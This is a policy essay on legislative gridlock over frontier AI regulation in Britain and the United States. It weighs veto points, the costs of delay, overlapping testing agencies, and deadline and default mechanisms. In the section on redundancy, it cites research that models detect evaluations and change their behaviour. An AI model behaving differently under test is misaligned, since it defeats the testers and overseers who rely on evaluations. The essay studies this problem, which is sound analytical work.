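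Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The party won a large majority, but by September 2026 its government had introduced no frontier AI bill, and there is no sign that it had done so by the start of December. A British government with a Commons majority can normally pass the laws it wants, because the House of Lords can delay most bills but can't stop them permanently. Parliament had no bill to block, so the cause of the inaction was probably inside the government. Ministers may have disagreed or preferred to wait. They have never formally abandoned the promise, so it is hard to call their inaction a refusal.

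One possible reason for waiting is that the institute needs the goodwill of foreign companies and governments. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China while proceeding carefully as calls for regulation grow. A company might share less with the institute if it expected the findings to lead to legal orders, though a legal duty to provide access would leave it less choice.

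In autumn 2026, ministers put more money into the existing arrangement. The Cabinet Office announced a package of measures on October 12 in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the package included a new incident response and some changes to legislation. On October 24, the government promised the institute another £120 million and pledged £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money will let the institute test more thoroughly, but developers can still refuse to be tested.

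On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which systems could build themselves without human control. He created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. But he asked companies only to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026) reports that he has acknowledged the existing approach might not always be enough. If a dispute among ministers was holding up a bill, the new cabinet committee could settle it.

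Members of Parliament had already proposed going further. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of powers to access models, require incident reports or stop an unsafe release. Developers told the committee they would not release unsafe models, but it found that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The committee, whose members come from three parties, wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session but cannot make the government introduce one.

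The committee would leave testing to the institute and create a separate regulator with the power to pause high-risk training, delay a release or suspend a service. The institute could then keep a cooperative relationship with developers because the regulator would give the orders. Ministers would use the institute's evidence to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the regulator would enforce the resulting requirements. This would make elected politicians responsible for a political judgment, but it would also create a new veto point. If ministers put off defining an unacceptable risk, the regulator might have no clear limit to enforce unless the bill set a provisional one.

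## Whether delay makes people less safe

Whether a stall like the one possible under the British committee's plan would make anyone less safe depends on what happens during the delay and how good the eventual decision would have been. Formal models of veto players can't settle this, because they include no downside to waiting.

### The case against veto points

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama uses the word "vetocracy" for a system that too many people can block. In *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (The American Interest, 2013), he applies it to American checks and balances, which he thinks make it extremely hard for an elected majority to act. He attributes much of this difficulty to polarisation. *Checks and Balances*, a notice from CDDRL, his research centre at Stanford, quotes him as saying that the system always depended on some cooperation between the parties and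 seized up as they became more ideological.

Fukuyama compares how Britain and the United States pass budgets. In Britain the Treasury drafts the budget under ministers' instructions, and the Commons usually approves it in a single vote within a week or two. An American budget spends months in committees while its supporters strike deals with individual members. Each deal gives lobbyists a chance to influence the bill, so veto points affect the laws that pass as well as blocking others. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress could have capped the size of banks in a law a few pages long. Instead it passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which ran to hundreds of pages and required many further rules that regulators had still not written years later. Fukuyama blames bank lobbying, though he concedes he can't link donations to particular votes.

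Boston Review (2025) argues that veto points favour the rich. Reformers have to win over the House, the Senate and the president, while their opponents need only one of the three, and wealthy groups have the best access to all of them. The essay's main example is universal health insurance, which other rich democracies have adopted despite powerful medical lobbies of their own. In the 1970s a bipartisan health plan cleared the House Ways and Means Committee, but the chairman, Wilbur Mills, kept it off the floor because he expected it to lose, so voters never found out who opposed it. The essay also notes that fewer than 5 percent of bills introduced in Congress since the Second World War have become law, but this is weaker evidence because members introduce many bills they don't expect to pass.

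The same imbalance exists in AI policy, where a handful of developers face a large and scattered public. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer advocacy group, told Congress in December 2025 that AI was already causing large-scale damage through fraud, automated discrimination and workplace surveillance. It also argued that skipping early guardrails doesn't speed up progress. Its list shows that harm occurs while Congress waits, but it is much harder to say how much of it a particular law would have prevented.

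Britain is an awkward case for these critics, because it has very few veto players and still has no frontier AI law.

### How far AI moves during a delay

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks the models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) estimates that this length doubles roughly every four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts the doubling time at 4.2 months.

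If Congress took 18 months to pass a testing law, the length of task the best model can handle would double 4.5 times at the four-month rate, growing about 23-fold. The model might handle a one-hour task when the bill was introduced and a 23-hour task, or about three working days, when it passed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a slower doubling time of about seven months for the whole period since 2019, and at that rate task length would grow about sixfold. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

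This does not mean that models become 23 times as dangerous. Correcting a mistake in someone's plan to make a pathogen may take less time than rewriting a company's accounting software, but it can be more dangerous. METR's best-known measure is based on tasks that a model can complete half the time. That success rate may be good enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, but not for one who gets caught after a single failure. Harm also depends on who has access to the model, how well its safeguards work, whether it does things nobody asked for, and whether defenders use the same tools. Some dangers may arrive suddenly. For example, models' skill at finding software flaws might cause little trouble until they find flaws faster than people can fix them.

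The length of the tasks a model can complete is a better guide to how quickly a rule goes out of date. Tests designed for a model that works for an hour may miss what a model can do in three days. This is a good reason to avoid a long gap between drafting a rule and enforcing it, and also a reason not to rush detailed tests into a statute, because Congress might take another 18 months to update them.

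### The case for veto points

The main objection to the presidential veto was that a power to stop bad laws is also a power to stop good ones. Alexander Hamilton admitted this in *The Federalist Papers* in 1788, but he thought losing a few good laws was acceptable because he considered constantly changing laws the worst fault of American government.

His argument is weaker for AI than for most subjects, because models keep changing the situation even when the law stays the same. But unstable law still causes problems. Any company that prepared early for Colorado's 2024 AI law prepared for duties that never took effect.

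Veto points can also protect existing safeguards, as when the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws from a bill the House had passed. Large technology companies, which have lobbied for federal law to override state law, might have welcomed the moratorium. If the House had been the only chamber, California might not have been able to enforce SB 53.

The fear of abuse dates back at least to Hamilton's essay. Michael Heller, in *The check and balances are working as intended*, agrees with Fukuyama that an unconstrained state gets more done, but is not convinced that checks and balances have paralysed American policy. Even The American Interest, in its summary of a later article on vetocracy, credits checks and balances with restraining some of President Trump's worst instincts.

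The Commerce Department didn't need anyone else's agreement to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5. A hearing beforehand might have prevented a mistaken restriction, but it would also have left the model available for longer if the danger was real.

People often want veto points in one place and not in another. Many safety advocates want it to be easy to pass a rule and hard to release a model. The Washington Examiner op-ed *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) opposes government approval before a model's release, on the grounds that the Food and Drug Administration's approval process has held back promising medicines. This is the critics' complaint about inaction, applied to products instead of laws, because a patient who goes without a useful drug while officials decide is also less safe.

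### Comparing the two mistakes

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a safeguard is needed. If it is, each month without it causes 100 units of harm. If it isn't, the rule wastes 10 units a month. The expected harm from a 12-month stall is 0.2 × 100 × 12, or 240 units.

Lawmakers who act at once risk imposing a needless rule. If that rule would last 60 months, the expected loss is 0.8 × 10 × 60 = 480, twice the loss from the stall. If they would end it after 24 months, the expected loss falls to 192, which is less than the loss from the stall. The two choices have equal expected losses when a needless rule lasts 30 months.

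| Chance that the safeguard is needed | Cost of a 12-month stall | Cost of a needless rule lasting 24 months | Cost of a needless rule lasting 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 | 216 | 540 |
| 20% | 240 | 192 | 480 |
| 40% | 480 | 144 | 360 |

Delay does less harm in both cases at 10 percent and more harm in both at 40 percent. Between about 17 and 33 percent, whether delay does more or less harm depends on how quickly lawmakers can undo a mistake.

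Veto points that delay a good rule also prolong a bad one, which is a problem for their defenders. A legislature that needs a year to pass a rule will probably also be slow to repeal it. If it stalled for 12 months and then passed the rule without knowing whether it was needed, the expected loss would be 240 from the stall and 480 from the needless rule, or 720 in total. A legislature that acted at once and corrected itself after 24 months would lose 192.

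Defenders can reply that a slow process filters out needless rules. With these numbers, a 12-month stall would not be worthwhile even if it stopped every needless rule and no needed ones, because the loss from the stall alone exceeds 192. A six-month stall would mean a loss of 120, and it would be worthwhile if it stopped more than 85 percent of needless rules and no needed ones.

Waiting is worth much less if nobody learns anything from it. If lawmakers pass the same rule a year later, they avoid 96 in needless costs but allow 240 in harm. The delay would have a net benefit only if the chance that the safeguard was needed was below one in eleven.

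The example also assumes that harm stays constant. If it grew by 10 percent a month, total harm over the 12-month stall would be about 428. A catastrophe is even harder to express as a monthly figure, because a legislature can repeal a needless rule but can't undo a mass-casualty attack. But a bad rule can do more than waste money. It might delay a model that finds new drugs, or require a test that gives false reassurance.

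### Where the sides disagree about the facts

People disagree most about how likely serious harm is and how fast it would grow. A year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence about whether the annual risk is 2 percent or 0.1 percent. People also disagree about how long mistakes last, what officials learn while they wait, and whether anyone else acts in the meantime, but there is some evidence on each of these.

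Bad rules can last for decades. Oregon's school budgets still depended on 1916 tax bases in the 1970s. AI laws have changed much faster so far. Colorado replaced its law within about two years, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI in about eight months. In both places, the companies facing the costs had good reason to press for relief. People harmed by a missing safeguard are rarely so well organised. A needless rule on large AI companies might therefore be closer to the 24-month case than the 60-month one, but two laws that changed before their main duties began are weak evidence.

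Delay sometimes leads to learning, as it did when California consulted experts before SB 53. Congress negotiated for months in 2026 but mostly produced new compromises over state law, which revealed more about what politicians would accept than about AI risks. Meanwhile, CAISI stopped publishing the research that could have informed legislators.

States have filled part of the gap, mostly with disclosure rules, and this has made a federal law harder to agree on. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said at a May 2026 event that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different laws (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). Each new state law protects some people immediately, but it also gives more politicians a law to defend against preemption.

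### Overlapping agencies as insurance

Other scholars defend divided power because it can catch mistakes. The political scientist Martin Landau opened a 1969 paper on duplication in government with the story of an airliner that had rudder trouble. The pilot landed safely using other features of the aircraft, and Landau thought government could become more reliable in the same way. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) quotes his main claim that adding spare parts one at a time makes failure exponentially less likely.

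Suppose three agencies test the same model, and each has a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. A lone agency also has nobody to correct it. Landau, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), warned that an organisation with the fewest possible parts could not detect its own errors.

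But the benefit depends on whether one agency can act alone. If any of the three can raise the alarm, overlap makes people safer. If all three must agree before the government can act, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing to agree, the government will fail to act 27 percent of the time. Landau's argument therefore supports having several testers more than giving each one a veto over new rules. Letting each agency halt releases on its own would also block some safe models. If each wrongly stopped 5 percent of them, the three together would stop about 14 percent.

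Agencies' mistakes may also share a cause. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA report, explains that adding backups cannot reduce the risk of failure below the chance that one event disables them all. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect evaluations and change their behaviour, which is a likely shared cause of mistakes in AI testing. If this fooled every tester in the same 5 percent of cases, three agencies together would still miss about 5 percent of dangerous flaws.

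The NSA, the Treasury, CISA and CAISI all answer to the US president, so a president who wanted less testing could weaken all four. The UK institute and the EU's AI Office are more useful as backups here because the president doesn't control them.

Agencies can also change their behaviour when they know that others are doing the same work. Ting (2003) objects in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* that earlier research ignored this. In his model, agencies choose how much effort to put in and may want different policies from the politicians they serve. Unlike an aircraft part, an AI tester might then do less because it expects another agency to find the flaw.

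Overlap can leave nobody responsible for the whole problem. Rost gives the example of American courts, which use several software tools to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The variety prevents one faulty tool from compromising sentencing nationwide, but no agency monitors the tools across states. Fukuyama complains in The American Interest that dividing financial regulation among many federal agencies made it easy to loosen the rules in the late 1990s and hard to tighten them after the 2008 crisis.

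### Adding a veto on purpose

Some people want to create new veto points for uses of AI that they consider especially dangerous. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that Congress ban the executive branch from using AI for certain sensitive work until Congress approves a specific system. He suggests that the ban cover criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. The president would send Congress a proposal describing the system, its safeguards, its test results and who could use it. Congress could amend the terms before approving them in an ordinary law. Congress would approve some activities in advance, such as the use of narrow AI systems and the development and testing of new systems. Officials who willfully broke the ban, and vendors who willfully helped them, would face civil and criminal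 penalties.

O'Keefe mainly worries that AI will remove a check that human employees provide. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an illegal order, and concern about prosecution and their reputations gives them reason to. An AI system built to obey would have no such reasons. He imagines a system that combines security-camera footage, purchased data and mortgage applications to find possible crimes and recommend prosecutions. A government could use it to investigate only its opponents. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* raises a related concern that AI may weaken checks in national security, such as leaks and tensions between agencies.

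Congress could write fixed rules instead. A bill from Senator Adam Schiff would require human control over AI-enabled weapons and prohibit some uses of AI in connection with nuclear weapons, according to PYMNTS. O'Keefe also supports clear rules, but thinks Congress can't foresee every design choice and would find it easier to judge a particular system.

O'Keefe acknowledges the objection that a gridlocked Congress would approve nothing, but thinks that automating the executive branch without stronger congressional oversight would be disastrous. He also wants a new congressional office with its own AI experts, split between majority and minority staff. The office would help members understand a proposal, but it wouldn't secure the votes to approve it. His model is Senate confirmation of senior officials, which takes a simple majority in one chamber. An ordinary law needs both chambers and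 usually 60 senators, so 41 senators could block even a safe and useful system.

The proposal is easiest to defend where abuse would do great damage and courts could do little to remedy it afterwards, and O'Keefe limits it mainly to such cases. Many agencies would be entirely exempt, which would reduce the harm from a stall. The proposal would do little about accidents with commercial models.

Without a vote in Congress, limits on the government's use of AI may depend on a contract. Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March 2026. In *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’*, Goodwin and Salem (2026) object that the government's dependence on private AI moves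 policy into procurement contracts, where the public has no say. Anthropic's refusal was already a kind of veto, and O'Keefe's plan would give elected politicians one.

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose letting universities and research communities veto military uses of their AI research. The veto would apply only to defined risks, such as violations of international law, and researchers could appeal. In their simple mathematical model, rules are about 13 percent enforceable in a chain of six institutions without a veto, and fully enforceable with one. But the model assumes this improvement, so it can't show that a real veto would work. They also admit that hostile groups could gain control of the veto.

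The effect of a new veto also depends on what happens if nobody uses it. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would let Congress veto export licences for AI technology, and the Washington Examiner's *Say no to veto* (2026) objects that this would add legislative gridlock to export controls. If Congress had to vote to stop a licence, though, gridlock would usually let the export go ahead, whereas under O'Keefe's plan it would keep the government's AI system switched off.

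## Rules that force a decision

O'Keefe wants a default outcome that restrains officials, but legislatures have also used defaults to make officials act. A deadlock-breaking rule forces a decision, or sets the outcome if the decision-makers don't agree in time.

A deadline alone often does not force a decision. Congress gave the EPA until April 1978 to write rules for hazardous-waste sites. The agency missed that deadline, and a federal court gave it until December 1979 and then until the autumn of 1980. In *State of Ill. v. Gorsuch* (1981), the agency was again asking the same court for more time.

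### Penalties for a late agency

Congress then tried a harsher kind of deadline. *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984* required the EPA to decide how companies must treat hundreds of wastes before putting them in landfills, ponds or wells. The agency had 45 months to cover a third of the listed wastes, 55 months for two-thirds and 66 months for all of them. If a waste still had no standard on the last date, May 8, 1990, nobody could dispose of it on land. People in the field called this a "hammer".

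The first two dates carried a "soft hammer". A company could still send an unregulated waste to a landfill if the site met new technical requirements, such as a double liner, and the company certified that it had no practical way to treat the waste.

The EPA issued only some of the standards due by the first two dates. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Waste Disposal Deadlines Approaching* (1990) reports a waste-treatment manager's view that these missed deadlines had made the rules look less severe than expected. But on May 8, 1990, the day the full ban would have begun, the agency announced the last of its rules, which covered 349 listed wastes (EPA, 1990).

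Under the same law, the EPA had six months after identifying a new hazardous waste to decide on land disposal, but no ban or other consequence followed if it was late. In March 1990 it added 25 organic chemicals to its test for toxic waste, according to a chronology by EPA (2020). It published treatment standards for the resulting wastes in September 1994, in *Land Disposal Restrictions Phase II*, about four years late. The contrast suggests that the ban mattered. However, six months was probably unrealistic, and the agency took 54 months, less than the 66 it had for the older wastes.

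The ban would have hurt companies more than the EPA, so they had a reason to want the agency to finish its rules. The law also let the EPA delay a ban for up to two years where treatment plants were too scarce. That may be why industry did not need to ask Congress for a postponement, whereas companies did seek one for the EU's AI duties. The deadlines also weakened White House review as a veto point, because a federal judge ruled in 1986 that reviewers could not hold back rules under the 1984 law past a statutory deadline.

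A hammer provision can't guarantee a good rule. Companies and environmental groups both challenged the 1990 standards, and an appeals court struck down some of them in 1992.

Congress used a gentler default for food labels. The *Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990* required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to propose rules within one year and finish them within two. If the FDA missed the second deadline, its proposals would become final unchanged. It missed that deadline, November 8, 1992, and the proposals became final.

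The draft rules lasted about two months. On January 6, 1993, before companies had to follow them, the FDA revoked them and issued rules that took account of more than 40,000 public comments. In *Food Labeling Regulations Implementing the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990* (1993), the FDA claimed that the hammer had "fully achieved its important purpose" by pushing everyone to settle. The FDA was explaining its own missed deadline, so it isn't a neutral judge of that, but it finished more than 20 sets of rules two months late, which compares well with the waste rules of the 1970s.

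The main weakness of this design is that the agency writes its own default. If it wants a weak rule, it can propose one and let it become final by missing the deadline. If it never publishes a proposal, no rule can become final.

Congress can also remove the hammer. It put a moratorium on the labelling rules for dietary supplements, whose makers had strong allies in both parties. As the moratorium neared its end in December 1993, three members asked the health secretary to delay the rules until Congress passed a separate supplement law, according to the Pink Sheet, a trade publication. A second hammer was due to take effect on December 31. Congress passed a less strict law for supplements the next year.

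### A package that Congress must reject as a whole

Most members of Congress may want the savings from closing military bases, but each one fights to keep bases in their own state or district open. A 1977 law made closures so slow and easy to challenge in court that the Defense Department effectively stopped closing large bases. In 1988 Congress let an independent commission choose which bases to close.

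The secretary of defense sends the commission a list of bases to close, which it can change. The Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* (2019) explains that the president can return the commission's version for more work, and that the round ends if he never forwards a list to Congress. Once Congress has the list, it has 45 days to reject all of it, or the closures go ahead. Members cannot remove individual bases, so they can't trade votes to save each other's.

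Congress can reject the list only by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto. A president who has just approved the list would probably veto it, so opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against rejecting the list.

The rules also prevent a committee from protecting the list by delaying a resolution against it. They set a deadline for the armed services committees and take the resolution away from a committee that misses it, according to an earlier Congressional Research Service report.

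Congress authorised five rounds of military base realignment and closure between 1988 and 2005. In *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process*, Tilghman (2025) puts the average reduction at 5 percent of the Defense Department's infrastructure, measured by replacement cost. The rounds cost $64.5 billion, compared with the commissions' estimates of $43 billion. A take-it-or-leave-it vote gets a package through, but legislators can't remove its mistakes first.

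But each round needs a new law. The authority expired in 2006, and the department asked for another round in every budget from fiscal 2013 to 2018. Congress refused every time, and the department stopped asking. The procedure can break a deadlock over which bases to close, but only after Congress has agreed to close some.

An AI commission could similarly combine audits, incident reports and limits on state law in one package. Its job would be harder because members of Congress disagree about whether to override state law at all. Members who expected to dislike the package would vote against creating the commission.

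### When a tie lets the applicant win

A tied vote at the Federal Election Commission leaves an old rule in place, but a tie at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees wholesale electricity prices, can let a new one take effect. Under the Federal Power Act, a utility or grid operator that wants to change its rates files the new terms, and they normally take effect after 60 days unless the commission acts, which it can't do when four commissioners split 2–2.

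This happened in September 2021 to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM wanted to loosen a minimum price that made it harder for state-subsidised power plants to win contracts in its auctions. The commissioners split two to two on the change, so it took effect as PJM had filed it.

The rule keeps a divided commission from freezing the electricity market, but it favors the applicant, who writes the proposal and wins ties. An earlier tie, in 2014, let the results of a New England auction worth about $3 billion stand. Public Citizen went to court, which held that there was no commission order to review. Congress changed the law in 2018 so that opponents can challenge a rate that takes effect through a tie, and each commissioner must now explain their position in writing. A federal appeals court upheld PJM's change in 2023 after an ordinary review.

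OpenAI's blueprint has a similar default, which lets a model go ahead if CAISI runs out of time. That default looks riskier for AI than for utilities, because a utility can refund an excessive charge but a developer can't retrieve a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers.

### A board with a substitute

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the Independent Payment Advisory Board to control spending on Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. If Medicare's chief actuary projected that spending would grow faster than a target, the 15-member board had to propose savings. Congress prepared for trouble with appointments by requiring the health secretary to write the proposal alone if the board failed to. The secretary then had to carry it out unless Congress passed a substitute, which normally had to save as much.

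An empty board therefore couldn't cause a stall, but it could give one official a great deal of power. No president ever filled a seat on the board, which opponents attacked as a threat to patients' care even though the law barred it from rationing care.

The substitute was never tested, because projected growth stayed below the target every year. Congress abolished the board in February 2018, when the actuary's projections still put the first trigger several years away. The 2010 law had tried to make this difficult by setting out a special procedure for ending the board, with a short window in 2017 and a three-fifths vote in both chambers. Congress missed the window but repealed the board anyway in an ordinary budget law. One Congress can't stop a later one from repealing its statutes, so a forcing rule lasts only as long as repeal is hard to pass.

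### Who must act to stop a rule

Many laws once gave Congress a much easier way to control agencies, the legislative veto, which let one chamber cancel an official decision by itself. In 1974, Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, won permission to remain in the United States. The House cancelled that permission the next year in a resolution that covered six people. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that such an act changes people's legal rights, so both chambers must agree to it and the president must have a chance to veto it. Justice Byron White complained in dissent that the ruling undermined nearly 200 statutes.

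The Congressional Review Act complies with that ruling because both chambers and the president must agree to cancel a rule. A petition by 30 senators can pull a stalled resolution out of committee, and opponents can't filibuster it. But presidents rarely want to cancel their own agencies' rules. Before 2017, Congress had used the law to cancel only one rule, the workplace ergonomics rule in 2001, shortly after George W. Bush replaced Bill Clinton. It cancelled 16 rules in 2017 and 2018, nearly all from the Obama administration.

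The REINS proposal, short for Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny, would reverse the default for major rules, such as those that cost the economy at least $100 million a year. These rules would not take effect unless both chambers and the president approved them within 70 days of legislative business. The House passed versions in 2011, 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2023, but the Senate passed none of them.

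Suppose current policy is 2 on the testing scale from 0 to 10, the House wants 6, the Senate's majority wants 5 and the president wants 3. The agency issues a stricter rule, and Congress can accept or cancel it but doesn't write its own.

| Procedure | What it takes to stop the rule | Strictest rule that survives |
|---|---|---|
| One-chamber veto | Either chamber | 8 |
| Congressional Review Act | Both chambers and the president | 10 |
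| REINS | Refusal or inaction by either chamber or the president | 4 |

*Chadha* therefore gave agencies more discretion, and REINS would take away more than they gained. REINS might also stop a rule at 4 that everyone in the example would accept, if Congress ran out of time.

The same case applies to AI policy. To veto an export licence under the AI Overwatch Act, for example, Congress would need either the signature of the president, whose own department had approved the licence, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A vote by one chamber or one committee would not be enough.

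The Congressional Review Act puts late AI rules at particular risk because it lets a new Congress vote to cancel rules that agencies finished in roughly the last 60 working days of the previous session. If the FRONTIER Act became law in June 2027, its first rules would be due that December. If the agency finished them nine months late, in September 2028, a new president and Congress could probably cancel them in 2029. The agency couldn't then issue a substantially similar rule without a new law, so it would have less authority than before it issued the rules.

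### Deadlines for AI rules

The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadlines are more like the EPA's 1978 deadline than the 1984 hammer provision. Developers who disliked the audits would be content to wait if the licensing rules were late.

Congress could imitate the 1984 law by barring large developers from releasing new models until the licensing rules exist. Developers would then want the agency to finish the rules. But if a staff shortage delayed the agency, the ban would block safe models as well as dangerous ones, and developers could argue that the ban was an unlawful prior restraint. They would also ask Congress to postpone the ban, and the experience of Colorado and the EU suggests that they might succeed.

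The 1990 approach would make the agency's draft licensing rules final on the due date. This would avoid a ban, and the damage from a bad draft could be limited if the agency replaced it as quickly as the FDA did. But the Under Secretary would first have to publish a draft, and a president who opposed the audits could prevent that. The FDA, by contrast, published most of its proposals about three weeks late.

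Congress could instead write a minimum rule into the statute that takes effect if the agency misses its deadline. The 1984 waste law did this for businesses that produce small amounts of waste, setting basic requirements that would apply if the EPA issued no rules by March 31, 1986. The EPA finished a week early. For AI audits, the statute could let any firm with no financial ties to the developer serve as assessor until licensing began. Some of those firms might be incompetent, but audits would start on time, and a reluctant official would gain little by waiting. This default would take effect automatically, unlike Article 41 of the EU AI Act, which the Commission may choose not to use.

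Mark and Scher warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI in any case. A default written into law would at least let some duty take effect while that procedure runs.

### Guaranteed votes

The 107 House Democrats who wrote to Speaker Johnson asked him to allow a vote. House members can force a bill out of committee without his permission if 218 of them sign a discharge petition and the bill has waited there for 30 legislative days. The letter had fewer than half the signatures a petition needs.

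A fast-track law would go further by guaranteeing a vote without a petition, as the base-closure law does for resolutions of disapproval. It could, for instance, require the House to vote on an AI commission's bill within 60 days. Under such a law, Johnson would have had to let members vote on a specific proposal, which would have made it easier to tell gridlock from refusal. The law would not create a majority for the bill or change the president's mind.

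Either chamber can also easily undo a guarantee like this, because the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules. In 2008, trade law entitled President Bush to a timely vote on a free-trade agreement with Colombia. Two days after he submitted it, the House voted 224 to 195 to suspend the deadline, without needing the Senate's consent or his signature. If the guaranteed vote comes too early, members may reject a bill they would have passed with another month of work.

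### Thresholds that trigger duties automatically

In a conference poster on why the United States has no AI safety law, Khan, Rushdi and Akengin propose laws that take effect only when AI crosses a specified risk threshold. Congress would agree on the duties in advance, perhaps while they still seemed remote, and would not need to vote again when AI reached the threshold.

Simpler thresholds already exist. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The developer then has to test the model for such risks and report serious incidents, among other duties. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act applied its heaviest duties to frontier developers with more than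 $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Revenue and computing power are easy to measure, but either can miss a dangerous model. A revenue threshold can miss a well-funded start-up that has a powerful model but few customers. A computing threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that needs three times the threshold today will need only 0.75 times the threshold in two years, and a developer could then build it without triggering any duty. A computing threshold can also catch a large model that poses little danger, which is why the EU lets developers contest the classification.

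A threshold based on what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, would track danger more closely. But someone has to test the model and decide whether it meets the threshold. If CAISI had that job, a White House that could stop CAISI from publishing could probably also delay its finding, which would keep the "automatic" duty from taking effect.

Congress also has to assign the decision to the right official. A 1985 law ordered automatic spending cuts when the budget deficit was too large, and it gave the calculation that determined the cuts to the Comptroller General, whom Congress can remove. The Supreme Court struck down that arrangement in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) because someone who answers to Congress can't execute the law.

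A duty triggered only by actual harm would avoid arguments over tests, but it would start too late for the first victims. Mark and Scher give the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956.

How long a threshold survives depends heavily on who set it. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. If the same threshold had been in a statute, Trump would have needed Congress to repeal it. Opponents could have filibustered the repeal, so gridlock would have protected the safety rule.

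### Dedicated committees and sunset clauses

The poster also recommends dedicated AI committees, as Gallego and Hickenlooper do in the Senate. Of the 150 AI bills it counts in Congress from 2017 to August 2025, 89 stalled in committee. Three passed, none of them on AI safety. These counts can't show whether a different committee would have advanced the bills.

The poster's statistics add little support. It reports that 4.23 percent of the 150 bills reached a final outcome, but three passed and Congress voted one down, which is 2.7 percent. The only notable predictor of a stall is having more sponsors, and its p-value of 0.027 is above the cut-off of about 0.004 that would apply under the poster's stated correction for testing 12 factors at once.

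A dedicated committee can also fail in the same way as the present ones. If it had sole jurisdiction and its chair opposed a testing bill, no other committee could take the bill up. A deadline after which any committee lost the bill would address that risk more directly. Either chamber can also abolish its own committees, and if a later Congress abolished the AI committee, the old ones would take back their jurisdiction.

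Khan and colleagues suggest using sunset clauses to pass AI laws faster. Legislators who distrust each other's long-term plans may accept a rule for three years that they would reject if it were permanent. The June draft of the Great American AI Act applied a three-year sunset to both sides of its compromise. The audits and public safety plans would end unless Congress renewed them, and so would the broadest limits on state law.

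If Congress deadlocked in the third year, developers would escape the federal audits but face state regulation again. Whether that pushed the parties towards renewal would depend on which loss they minded more. If only the limits on state regulation expired, companies that wanted a national standard would have to bargain for an extension while the audits continued, whereas safety advocates would have to bargain if only the audits expired.

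Broad support doesn't guarantee that a law will be renewed. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired on September 30, 2025, although both parties and most of the affected companies wanted to keep it. Congress revived it about six weeks later, but only for a short period. If an AI law requiring audits lapsed for that long, a developer could release a model without one, and restoring the law would not undo the release.

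## Powers that apply when no decision is made

A dangerous model may appear after a safety law has lapsed or while a rule is late. A fallback power lets a named body act when nobody has made the ordinary decision, but the body has to choose to use it. The European Commission, for instance, has never used its fallback powers under Articles 41 and 56(9) of the AI Act.

### The parts of a fallback power

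A fallback power needs a trigger, a holder, permitted acts, a time limit, review and a way to end. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 contains a power with all six. The Secretary of Labor (the holder) can act when a toxic substance or new hazard puts workers in grave danger (the trigger). The Secretary may then issue a binding emergency standard without first taking public comments (the permitted act). A permanent standard is due within six months (the time limit). Employers can challenge the emergency standard in a federal appeals court (review), and the permanent standard replaces it (the end). The emergency standard also serves as the published draft of the permanent one, so issuing it starts the ordinary process.

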